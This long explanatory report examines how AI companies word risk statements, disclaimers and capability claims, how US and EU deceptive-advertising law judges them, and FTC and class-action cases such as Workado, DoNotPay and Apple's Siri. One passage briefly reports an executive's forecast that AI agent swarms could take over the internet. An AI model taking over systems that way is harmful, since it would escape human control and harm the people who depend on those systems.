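# Risk claims and disclaimers in the marketing of AI products

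## What AI companies say about risk, and to whom

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) make public statements about risk in advertisements, in the small print under a chatbot's text box, and in contracts, technical reports, interviews and documents for investors. Sellers of other risky products also disclose risks. Drug makers list side effects, and any company that offers shares to the American public must list what could go wrong. But an AI company's statements can differ unusually widely. One company may advertise a helpful assistant, concede in small print that the assistant gets things wrong, and have a chief executive who talks about catastrophe. People disagree about how to interpret these statements. In September 2026, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and described a debate that ran from fears over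 "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### The basic terms

A *capability claim* is a statement, express or implied, about what an AI product can do or how well it does it. In 2025, Andrew Stirk, head of brand marketing at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, introduced an advertising campaign with the promise that "what once seemed impossible is now within reach", Creative Salon reported. The term covers promises like this one, which nobody could test, as well as claims that would be easy to test, such as a score on a published exam.

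A *danger claim* is a seller's public statement that its own AI could cause serious harm, usually because it is so capable. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that could take over the entire internet. As reported, the forecast was about AI in general and not Claude, but most listeners will easily connect it to the product because Amodei runs a company that builds such systems. A seller can also make a danger claim by withholding or restricting a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

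Statements by people who have left a company fall outside the definition, because they no longer speak for a seller. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The communication scholar Michael Serazio quotes the post in an essay on AI advertising, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The post is evidence of what some insiders think.

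A *safety claim* is a seller's statement that its product is safe, tested or suitable for a group of users. An example is Anthropic's "strongest safeguards", the phrase in City AM's headline. "Strongest" is a comparison, so anyone checking the claim needs to know what the safeguards are being compared with.

A *disclaimer* limits what the seller promises or accepts responsibility for, and a *warning* is meant to make the user act more carefully. In the terms of use for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot (Microsoft, 2025), the warning "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" comes just before the disclaimer "Use Copilot at your own risk". Many sentences are both. The seller hopes a disclaimer will hold up in a later dispute, but a warning is useless unless somebody notices it beforehand. *Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output, and *over-reliance*, which a warning should prevent, means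 acting on that output when it is wrong.

### Where the statements appear

A company can describe the same risk differently to different readers without acting in bad faith. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe enough to use, suggests that technical reviewers, regulators and the public may each need their own form of communication. The differences become a problem when they change the substance, and readers need to know who wrote each version, and for whom, to notice this.

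Television and web advertisements reach people who have not yet chosen a product, including many who dislike AI. Brand marketers commission them and an outside agency makes them. Creative Salon's credits for Anthropic's 2026 Super Bowl ads list an agency called Mother and a client team of four, all with brand, creative or marketing titles. Mother London's *A rallying cry for like minded problem solvers* measures the campaign's success by more than 2,100 press stories, a sevenfold increase in searches for Claude and a climb from 41st to 7th in the app store rankings. None of those figures shows whether viewers came away with an accurate idea of what Claude can do.

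Advertisers who mention risk at all tend to present it as something they have under control. Stirk called Anthropic's 2025 film "both a rallying cry and a promise" for responsible AI (Axios, *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude*, 2025), and Mother's creative chief said it "reframes AI as the solution rather than another threat". Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency.

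**The disclaimer under the chat box** reaches people who are already using the product, when they might act on an answer. Designers and the staff who write interface text usually produce it, sometimes in a hurry. In *Disclaimer*, a work ticket at Mozilla, ngrato asked for text to show users "so they know that the mode is not perfect", could find no official wording, and passed the matter to the design and content team. In workplace software, the customer may write the disclaimer instead of the seller. Moveworks' *AI Disclaimers*, the documentation for an assistant that companies buy for their employees, explains how each customer can do this. Users have to look elsewhere for fuller accounts, such as OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth*, which explains that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and can invent quotations and references.

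A company's legal department writes the terms of use to settle in advance what the company does and does not owe. Every user accepts the terms, but probably few read them. Lawyers are the ones who read them closely, often after something has gone wrong.

**System cards.** A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer's own research and safety staff write most of it, and they want to convince specialists that the testing was serious. Researchers, officials, journalists and large customers read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people still use the older name "model card". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards for models that anyone can download, and found that their safety sections often use phrases such as "may generate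 harmful content" without naming the tests or failures behind them. The amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended more on which company made the model than on how popular the model was. Cards from Meta and Google used more of it than cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

**Interviews and essays.** These have the most mixed audience. Journalists, legislators, investors, possible recruits and rivals all follow what a chief executive says, while ordinary customers mostly hear about it through the news. The executive is the author, often with help from communications staff. The purpose may be to promote a new law, build a reputation for candour, or attract investors' attention. Outsiders can rarely tell which, and an executive may well want all three.

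**Securities filings.** A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must disclose its *risk factors*, the things that could harm the company and its investors. Lawyers do much of the drafting. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, lists four people at the company and ten at two outside law firms who are to receive copies. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names two more firms, Cooley and Wachtell, as working on OpenAI's filing. The lawyers want to make sure no investor can later complain that the company hid a danger, so they tend to include remote possibilities. A long list is therefore weak evidence of what management thinks is likely. Commentators disagree even about the tone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest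 in history, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business.

### Four jobs for one sentence

A risk statement can inform the user, limit the company's liability, advertise the product's power, or earn trust. Some version of "AI can make mistakes" appears under many chatbots and can serve each of these purposes a little.

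The warning that AI can make mistakes is true, but most people already know it. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The survey also asked people to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for every one who marked it as unhelpful, compared with 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Three of the five authors work at Google, which sells a chatbot with a notice of this kind under it. The exercise also measured what people like to read, which may differ from what makes them check. Still, readers who already know that AI makes mistakes may learn more from being told what to do about them.

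The economist Joshua Gans, in *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, paraphrases the same line as "don't blame us if this isn't reliable". On that reading, the line is meant for a future court, and whether it changes what the user does hardly matters. *Code Red!* (2025), a paper on language models and harmful programming requests, similarly argues that when a model attaches a warning to its own answer, the warning does not reduce the risk in the content but shifts responsibility to the user, who may ignore or misunderstand the warning.

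Risk statements can also advertise a product, which is the function people least expect of them. Serazio argues that if AI can wipe out civilisation, customers will assume that it can manage their email, so a danger claim can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it and whether or not the danger is real. "AI can make mistakes" has this effect only faintly. The word "can" presents errors as exceptions, and a user may infer that the product is normally right. A warning such as "This system often invents facts" would not promote the product in this way.

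A company that volunteers a weakness looks honest, which can make its AI's answers seem more trustworthy too. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of how disclaimers on AI-generated information work in practice, with comparisons to finance and medicine, raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer as a sign of transparency or self-awareness and so trust the system more. If that happens often, disclaimers defeat their purpose as warnings. Ortutay describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

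### Why wording, placement and timing are product decisions

A lawyer can draft the sentence, but whoever decides its final form, where it appears and how often strongly influences which of the four purposes it serves.

Small changes in wording affect how strongly a disclaimer warns the user. The blog post *AI Disclaimers* (mvark, 2024) records the lines that several chatbots carried in June 2024. ChatGPT's told users to "Check important info", while Pi's gave a much stronger instruction, "please don't rely on its information". Groq, a chip company with a chat page, wrote that accuracy "cannot be guaranteed", which reads like a contract clause and gives the user nothing to do. Google's line under Gemini mentioned inaccurate information, "including about people". The later version quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check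 it", is shorter and no longer mentions errors about people. The wording of probabilities can also matter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that an audience may take a risk less seriously on hearing that 90% of the time it will not happen.

A disclaimer's placement determines whether readers connect it with what it describes. Guidewire, a software company, tells its designers to put an AI disclaimer at the bottom of the element it applies to, not in a general page footer, which might satisfy a company that only wanted to have included the disclaimer somewhere. It also tells them to omit the disclaimer where there is no real limitation to report.

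Timing is harder, because warnings lose their effect when repeated. Moveworks lets customers set messages in three places, one of which attaches the text to every answer, and advises them to avoid that one or keep it very short. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating a general warning to regular users, but allow that newcomers may need it more often. Showing fewer warnings is also dangerous if the important ones disappear. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers had become rarer from one generation of models to the next. They appeared in 14% of answers about managing and treating symptoms, but in only 4% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about the safety and interactions of medicines. It seems unlikely that anyone chose this order deliberately, but if a company does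 not decide when its product should warn users, the pattern depends on how the model happens to be trained.

Microsoft's design guide *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* uses Gemini's line as an example. The guide notes that the line may reduce over-reliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with the system's actual users.

### Questions for the writer or the judge of a risk statement

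Anyone who has to draft one of these statements, or decide what to make of one, needs answers to the following:

- What exactly does the company assert, and about what: this product, this version of it, or AI in general?
- Who will read the statement, and when? A person choosing a product, a person about to act on an answer and a person who has already suffered harm need different things from it.
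- Who wrote it, who approved it, and how does that part of the company measure success?
- Which of the four jobs did the writer intend, and which will it do for a reader who knows nothing of the intention?
- What can the reader do differently after reading it? If the answer is nothing, it is not much of a warning.
- What evidence does the company hold, and can an outsider see it?
- Where does the statement stand in relation to the thing it qualifies, and how many times will the same person see it?
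- What has the company told its other audiences about the same risk?
- Has anyone tried the statement on real users, and what result would have made the company change it?

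## How to work out what an AI advertisement claims and whether the proof suffices

Between 2022 and 2024 an Arizona company called Workado, then trading as Content at Scale AI, advertised a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It claimed the tool was 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that Workado had no adequate evidence for the figure. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The case is useful to study because the claim was a plain number and the test results behind it are public.

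The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants to enforce existing law when a case involves AI "no differently than when it does not", as quoted by Laura Kim, a lawyer who represents companies before the agency. The FTC's method comes from two policy statements of the 1980s. The first, on deception (FTC, 1983), treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to that consumer. The agency does not have to find anyone who was fooled. The second (FTC, 1984) requires sellers to have evidence for their factual claims before they make them.

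### What the advertisement claims

The first step is to copy the express claims word for word. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado quotes the company's website. Workado claimed that its AI detector "can predict with 98.3% accuracy" who or what wrote a text, that it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia, and that it was "one of the most trusted" tools of its kind. The exact wording matters because 98% accuracy on ChatGPT's writing would be a much smaller claim than 98% accuracy on everyone's writing.

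The next step is to identify the implied claims, which a reader takes from the advertisement although no sentence states them. Workado sold its detector to marketers, who would naturally assume that the 98% applied to marketing copy, although Workado did not write that it had tested the detector on such copy. The FTC also treats any sale as an implied claim that the product is fit for the purpose for which it is sold. To find other implied claims, the agency looks at the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the kind of transaction. If the meaning is still unclear, it may require outside evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement.

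An advertisement is judged by its *net impression*, which is what the whole advertisement conveys to a reasonable consumer. The FTC quotes an older ruling that says to examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An advertisement can therefore deceive even if every sentence in it is true, and small print may not correct the impression. A simple check for a writer is to show the draft once to somebody outside the company, take it away, and ask what the product does.

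Many advertisements have more than one reasonable meaning. The seller is liable if any of them is false, even if some customers understood the advertisement correctly. The seller is not liable for every misunderstanding, though. In the FTC's example, a few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but bakers need not correct them.

Whether a reading of an advertisement is reasonable depends on the audience. When a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. It judges a drug advertisement to doctors by what doctors know, and an advertisement for a supposed cure aimed at dying patients by how such patients are likely to read it. Workado's main targets were advertisers, marketers and students. An engineer who reads "98.3% accuracy" will want to know what the test data were, but a student afraid of being accused of cheating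 probably won't think to ask.

### Whether the claim matters, and whether it is a claim at all

A claim is *material* if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy or use a product. This step is usually short because the FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies pay to advertise only what customers care about. It also presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics, such as a detector's accuracy, are material.

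*Puffery* is praise so vague that no reasonable consumer takes it as a statement of fact, so the law ignores it. A number such as 98.3% can't be puffery, but "one of the most trusted" might be, depending on what surrounds it. In a case from the 1970s, a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase seriously. The FTC disagreed because, among the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase gave buyers one more reason to think the antenna was better than its rivals. Workado's boast about trust appeared right beside its accuracy figure, and a reader could easily take the two together.

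The agency generally does not act against honest opinions if consumers understand where they come from. It can act if the speaker does not hold the opinion, if the seller misrepresents the speaker's qualifications, or if the audience reasonably takes the opinion as a statement of fact. A chief executive who says "I think this is the best medical assistant available" is therefore still subject to the rules.

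The FTC is also less likely to bring a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. A chatbot may be cheap and used daily, but its users often can't easily spot a wrong answer because they are asking about something they don't know.

### What the seller must have on file

*Substantiation* is the evidence a seller must have for a factual claim before making it. The FTC reasons that anyone who states a fact about a product also implies having a reasonable basis for it. A seller who lacks that basis has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true. Later proof can still help, because the FTC may decide that a true claim is not worth pursuing or may write a narrower order, but it doesn't promise to do either.

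The amount of evidence a company needs depends first on what its advertisement says. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Where an advertisement suggests no particular level of proof, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. For an AI detector, most of these factors favor requiring a lot of evidence, because a wrong result can get a student punished and assembling a few thousand texts of known authorship is not expensive. A company selling an AI that suggests films could rely on less evidence.

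Sellers need evidence for implied claims too, including ones they never meant to make, as long as the reading is reasonable. Listing these claims comes before looking at the proof because test results may support an advertisement's literal wording without addressing what customers took it to mean.

### The European average consumer

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) addresses many of the same issues. Its imagined reader is the "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Under the directive, courts use their own judgement, rather than a statistical test, to decide how this person would typically react. If the seller aims at a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group, as in America.

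The directive distinguishes misleading actions from misleading omissions. A misleading action gives false information, or presents correct information in a way likely to deceive, about matters such as the product's risks, fitness for purpose, expected results or test results. A misleading omission leaves out, hides or obscures information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, with some allowance for limited space. Both must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision, such as buying or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have made. This requirement is roughly equivalent to materiality in the American test. The directive also permits a form of puffery, namely exaggerated statements and statements "not meant to be taken literally".

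Workado's claim would probably fail in Europe as well, both as a misleading account of test results and for omitting what kind of text the tests had used. But there are differences that a seller should know about:

- The directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession. A student who paid for the detector would qualify, while a marketing agency would have to rely on separate rules about advertising to businesses.
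- A court or authority can order the seller to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. The directive does not itself require the seller to have held that evidence on the day the advertisement appeared.
- Breaking a voluntary code can be misleading if the seller advertises that it is bound by the code and the broken commitment was firm and verifiable. An AI company that advertises its adherence to an industry safety code should read this provision carefully.

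Critics have long complained that real shoppers are less rational than the "average consumer" assumed in law. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in November 2024, in a case about an Italian bank that offered insurance together with its loans. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's judgement, but required it to be "duly established" that the particular practice had materially distorted behaviour. Anyone arguing that a chatbot's fluent, confident style misleads buyers about its accuracy would therefore need evidence about that chatbot and its buyers, not just a general theory of human credulity.

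In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance but applies directly in every member state, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

### What Workado's 98% measured

The model in Workado's detector came from a bachelor's thesis by two students in Norway, Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, who put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on 20,000 abstracts of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reports an accuracy of 98.2% on abstracts that were not in the training data. The figure was genuine, but it was for a different task from the one Workado was selling. The FTC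 alleges that Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing and other everyday text its customers submitted.

The two students had also published far worse results for non-academic text. The model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI texts was 74.5%. The table shows these percentages as errors.

| 1,000 texts | Share correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
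| Any kind, as advertised | 98% | 20 |
| AI-written, non-academic | 53.2% | 468 |
| Human and AI mixed, non-academic | 74.5% at best | 255 |
| Any kind, tossing a coin | 50% | about 500 |

People who retell the case often confuse the second and third rows. The FTC did so itself when it announced the settlement in April 2025. Its press release gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The comparison is close to the truth for AI-written text but wrong for the detector as a whole. If both of the students' figures come from one test with 500 texts of each kind, the detector missed 234 of the AI texts, which leaves only about 21 human texts wrongly flagged. Tossing a coin would have wrongly flagged about 250.

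The detector thus usually erred by labeling AI writing as human. This was the worst kind of error for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-generated copy would be noticed, because it gave false reassurance. It would have mattered less to a teacher worried about accusing innocent students. Neither got 98% accuracy, and even on the more favorable figure, the detector made nearly thirteen times as many errors as advertised.

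Training on one kind of text can easily cause a gap like this. Developers show such a model labelled examples of human and AI writing and adjust it until its answers match the labels, so it learns whatever happens to separate the two groups. In research abstracts, this might be ChatGPT's habit of opening with a broad statement, or the absence of the awkward technical detail that human scientists include. Product descriptions lack that detail whoever writes them, and Claude's habits differ from ChatGPT's. When the signs it learned are missing, the model defaults to calling the text human. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC called the model "incapable of performing with 98 percent accuracy for its intended purpose".

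Workado could have chosen a detector for which its claim about Wikipedia was true. Sivesind and Winje published twelve detectors on the same page, four trained on Wikipedia introductions and four on a mixture of introductions and abstracts, but Workado used one trained only on abstracts. But broader training might not have been enough. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, a study of detectors built on RoBERTa, the same base model as Workado's, found that their performance fell sharply when the topic or the AI author changed, and that adding more training data did not eliminate the drop. Some of those detectors confidently labelled human writing as machine-made, the opposite of Workado's problem, so a seller can't predict the direction of the errors and has to measure it.

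### How to design an accuracy test

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 lists the records Workado must keep about any test it relies on. The order binds only Workado, but the list is a decent guide for everyone else. Workado must be able to show why the test data suit the expected uses, how many examples of each class they contained, and how it kept training and test data separate. It must also keep any confusion matrices, which are tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer.

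**A representative sample** resembles what customers will actually submit. For Workado, this meant blog posts, advertisements and student essays of the usual lengths, with AI versions from every model named in the advertisement. In a broader test described by Chicago Booth, the researchers Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas collected about 2,000 human passages from six kinds of writing, including novels, résumés and restaurant reviews. They had four AI models produce similar texts, then ran everything through four detectors and measured each type of error separately.

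**Two error rates** are necessary because a single accuracy figure doesn't show who the mistakes harm. A false positive is a human text labeled as AI, and a false negative is an AI text labeled as human. Even on research abstracts, where the students' model did best, their figures work out at about 33 false positives per 1,000 human texts and 3 false negatives per 1,000 AI texts. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 abstracts, the detector would catch nearly all of those but also flag about 30 of the 900 human ones. Its accuracy would still be about 97%, but nearly a quarter of the flagged authors would be innocent.

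The two rates also trade off against each other. A detector gives each text a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. In one of its developers' tests on text from 2025 models, a newer detector, *modernbert-ai-text-detector*, caught only 13% of the AI texts at a threshold that flagged 1% of human ones. The developers also tell users to set the threshold with human text of the kind they work with. Few advertisements disclose this much, but a seller who quotes one of the rates should quote the other at the same threshold.

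**Enough cases** reduce the effect of luck on the result. A detector that gets 98 texts right out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 99.8%, so its true accuracy could well be 94%. With 980 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 97% to 98.8%. The seller has to calculate this interval for each error rate separately. If a test has only 100 human texts and the detector flags none of them, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. A large test doesn't make up for using the wrong kind of text. The students' test on abstracts used 3,000 texts, enough to estimate accuracy to within about half a percentage point, but it gave Workado's customers almost no information about accuracy on blog posts.

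**Retesting** is necessary whenever the product or the conditions it works in change. New AI models write differently from old ones, so a detector can become less accurate even if it hasn't changed. The FTC's order requires Workado to have adequate and timely evidence every time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets this as requiring new tests for every new claim. The order's wording is less strict, and an old test should be enough if its results still apply to the current product and current AI writing. The simplest precaution is to record the model version and test date behind every published figure, and to withdraw the figure when either is out of date.

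Qualified people must do the testing objectively, but they can be the seller's own staff, and customers may never see the results. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testers, but the FTC declined, saying the order already gave enough protection. The agency also dropped an earlier plan to make Workado describe its evidence on its web pages.

### Phrases without a number

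Much AI advertising contains no checkable figures. The same procedure still works, but most of the effort goes into deciding what the advertisement's wording means.

An advertisement that says an AI product "works like a lawyer" expressly compares it with a profession. A customer might infer that the product knows the law where they live, notices problems they did not ask about, warns them of deadlines, and makes serious mistakes no more often than a lawyer would. A law firm will probably understand the phrase to mean a fast drafting tool whose output somebody must review. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer may understand it to mean a substitute for one, and a seller who targets tenants has to prove the claim as tenants understand it. The phrase is material because it concerns the product's purpose and often whether the customer can avoid a lawyer's fee. It is hard to defend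 as puffery if the rest of the page describes legal tasks the product will carry out. Good evidence would compare the product with lawyers on those same tasks, with experienced lawyers grading the work without knowing who or what produced it and counting dangerous errors separately from clumsy ones.

"PhD-level" is a vague claim. It could mean that the model answers exam questions as well as people with doctorates do, that it can carry out original research, or that its answers in every subject are as dependable as an expert's. A company may have excellent evidence for the first meaning but sell to students who understand the third. Since the seller is liable for any reasonable reading that is false, it is safest to state the specific result, such as "scored as well as doctoral students on a written physics exam", which is less exciting but which the company can prove.

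An advertisement that calls a product "autonomous" claims that people will have little to do. Buyers may conclude that they can leave the system alone, and that when it fails it will stop before doing damage. Accuracy on single steps is poor evidence for this. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, it will finish a task of twenty independent steps only about 67% of the time. The seller needs to test whole tasks from start to finish, record every time a person stepped in, and report what happened in the failures. It should also disclose any human staff who help behind the scenes, because customers are likely to take "autonomous" to mean that their work is unnecessary.

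### Benchmark scores in advertisements

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks for AI systems. An advertisement that quotes a benchmark score makes a "tests prove" claim, so the seller must at least have run the test and got the result. But the advertisement usually also implies that the product will do similarly well for the customer. Workado's figure was in effect a benchmark score that somebody else had obtained honestly, but on the wrong kind of text.

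Before accepting a score, a reader should check whether it belongs to the version on sale or to a larger one given more computing time. It is just as important to check how many attempts the model was allowed. A model that solves a certain problem 60% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 99% of the time, but the second figure is relevant only to a customer who can recognise the right answer among five. The reader should also check whether the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, because the score would then partly measure memory.

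Comparisons with rivals need extra care because a company can give its own model better tools or more attempts than it gives competing models and still publish correct numbers. Under the European Union's rules on comparative advertising, a comparison must be objective and concern features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. An AI company that has run forty benchmarks and published only the six it won would find it hard to show that those six are representative.

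## Which exaggerated AI claims have been pursued, and what they cost the seller

*AI washing* means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what that AI can do. The law firm DLA Piper counted thirteen FTC cases about it between 2024 and May 2026, including Workado's (*FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context*, 2026). The sellers described below settled, usually without admitting or denying the allegations, so most of what follows about how their products worked is the accusers' account, which no court has tested.

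### Professional substitutes: DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The agency also challenged two narrower claims, described in its letters to people who commented on the case: that the service could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only an email address, and that a general subscription included certain features that were not part of it.

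DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The money was meant for customers, though some news reports called it a fine. DoNotPay may still advertise that its service performs like a lawyer if it gets evidence to support the claim.

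### Security and detection: Evolv and IntelliVision

Evolv Technologies sells AI-based weapon scanners to schools and stadiums, and advertised that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, and had set off alarms for laptops and water bottles. Evolv paid the agency nothing, but it had to let some of its school customers cancel their contracts. Because the company relies on multi-year contracts, cancellations could cost it more than the $193,000 DoNotPay paid.

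The following month the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision also settled without paying anything. In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) groups both cases with those against DoNotPay and Workado as ordinary applications of deception law to performance claims.

### Promised earnings: Air AI, Growth Cave and FBA Machine

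The largest judgments have been against companies that sold AI as a way to get rich. Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace customer service staff, and sold it with business coaching and licences to resell the service. CFO Dive reports that, according to the FTC's complaint, the company told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days and that some could make millions. It also guaranteed refunds. The FTC alleged that the company rarely honoured the guarantee, that many buyers never recovered what they had paid, and that individual buyers lost as much as $250,000. Together, buyers lost roughly $19 million.

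In March 2026 Air AI and its owners accepted an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC suspended nearly all of the judgment because the defendants could not pay, leaving $50,000 due within 60 days. The suspension depends on the accuracy of the financial statements they gave under oath (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

Growth Cave sold online courses and software that would supposedly let people run their own course business. It promised that the software, GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100% of the process". The FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set their own appointments and type in the messages to potential customers, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). The agency estimated that the scheme cost consumers nearly $50 million. The $48.6 million judgment was again partly suspended,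 but the FTC took much more from these defendants than from Air AI's. One chief executive had to sell a multimillion-dollar house and the other a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. An operations manager settled separately for $35,000.

FBA Machine guaranteed income from online shops run with AI-powered software. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) puts the alleged fraud at more than $15 million and the judgment at $15.7 million, part of which was suspended.

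People sold worthless business opportunities long before chatbots, and AI was not essential to any of these schemes. Sellers mainly used the promise of automation to explain why the buyer would have so little to do.

### Invented features: Cox Media Group

Cox Media Group, an American media company, offered small businesses a service called Active Listening. It would supposedly overhear conversations through phones, televisions and speakers, use AI to pick out likely customers, and show them ads. Its websites urged businesses not to "Just Know What They're Searching For" but to "Know What They're Talking About", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026).

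According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. They also said that consumers had opted in, meaning that people had accepted various apps' terms of service. The agency said this was not consent and that the product would have broken the law in another way if it had worked as advertised.

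Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, to help compensate Cox's customers. The settlement became final in August 2026, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). The orders put the companies under FTC oversight for twenty years, PPC Land reports. This is the clearest example here of a seller whose AI did not exist.

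### Features advertised before they existed: Apple's Siri

Apple's case was different because the company intended to build what it advertised. It showed a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, at a developer event in June 2024, and promoted it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, although the features were not ready. Apple postponed them in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements after they had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

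The first of two challenges came from the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews American advertising. Apple's website listed AI features under the label "available now", which the reviewers thought implied that all of them were available, including the missing Siri features (Thurrott, *Apple Removes ‘Available Now’ Label From its Apple Intelligence Page*). Apple paid nothing, but it removed the label and permanently dropped a video demonstration. According to BBB National Programs (2025), which runs the division, Apple disagreed with the findings about features that users already had but said it would follow the recommendations.

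The second was a class action, in which a few buyers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Peter Landsheft sued in March 2025, claiming that buyers had overpaid for phones that lacked the promised features. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that Apple agreed to pay $250 million, admitted no wrongdoing, and described the dispute as being about "the availability of two additional features". The agreement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 or 15 Pro model between June 2024 and March 2025. The basic payment is $25 a phone and can rise to $95 if few people claim.

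In July 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to Apple's settlement over Siri, making no finding on whether Apple had broken the law (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Five of the plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth far more than others', but the judge thought the missing features had the same value on every phone. The order set the final hearing for September 2027, while Lake's later report gives 24 February 2027. Nobody receives money before final approval, and the settlement does not end all the litigation over Siri, as The Next Web points out. Buyers also proposed a class action in Canada, according to heise online's *After report by consumer advocates*.

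### What the FTC will and will not pursue

The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay in September 2024, under the Biden administration, as part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep covering five companies. Three of the others, including FBA Machine, had promised earnings, while the fifth, Rytr, had not exaggerated anything.

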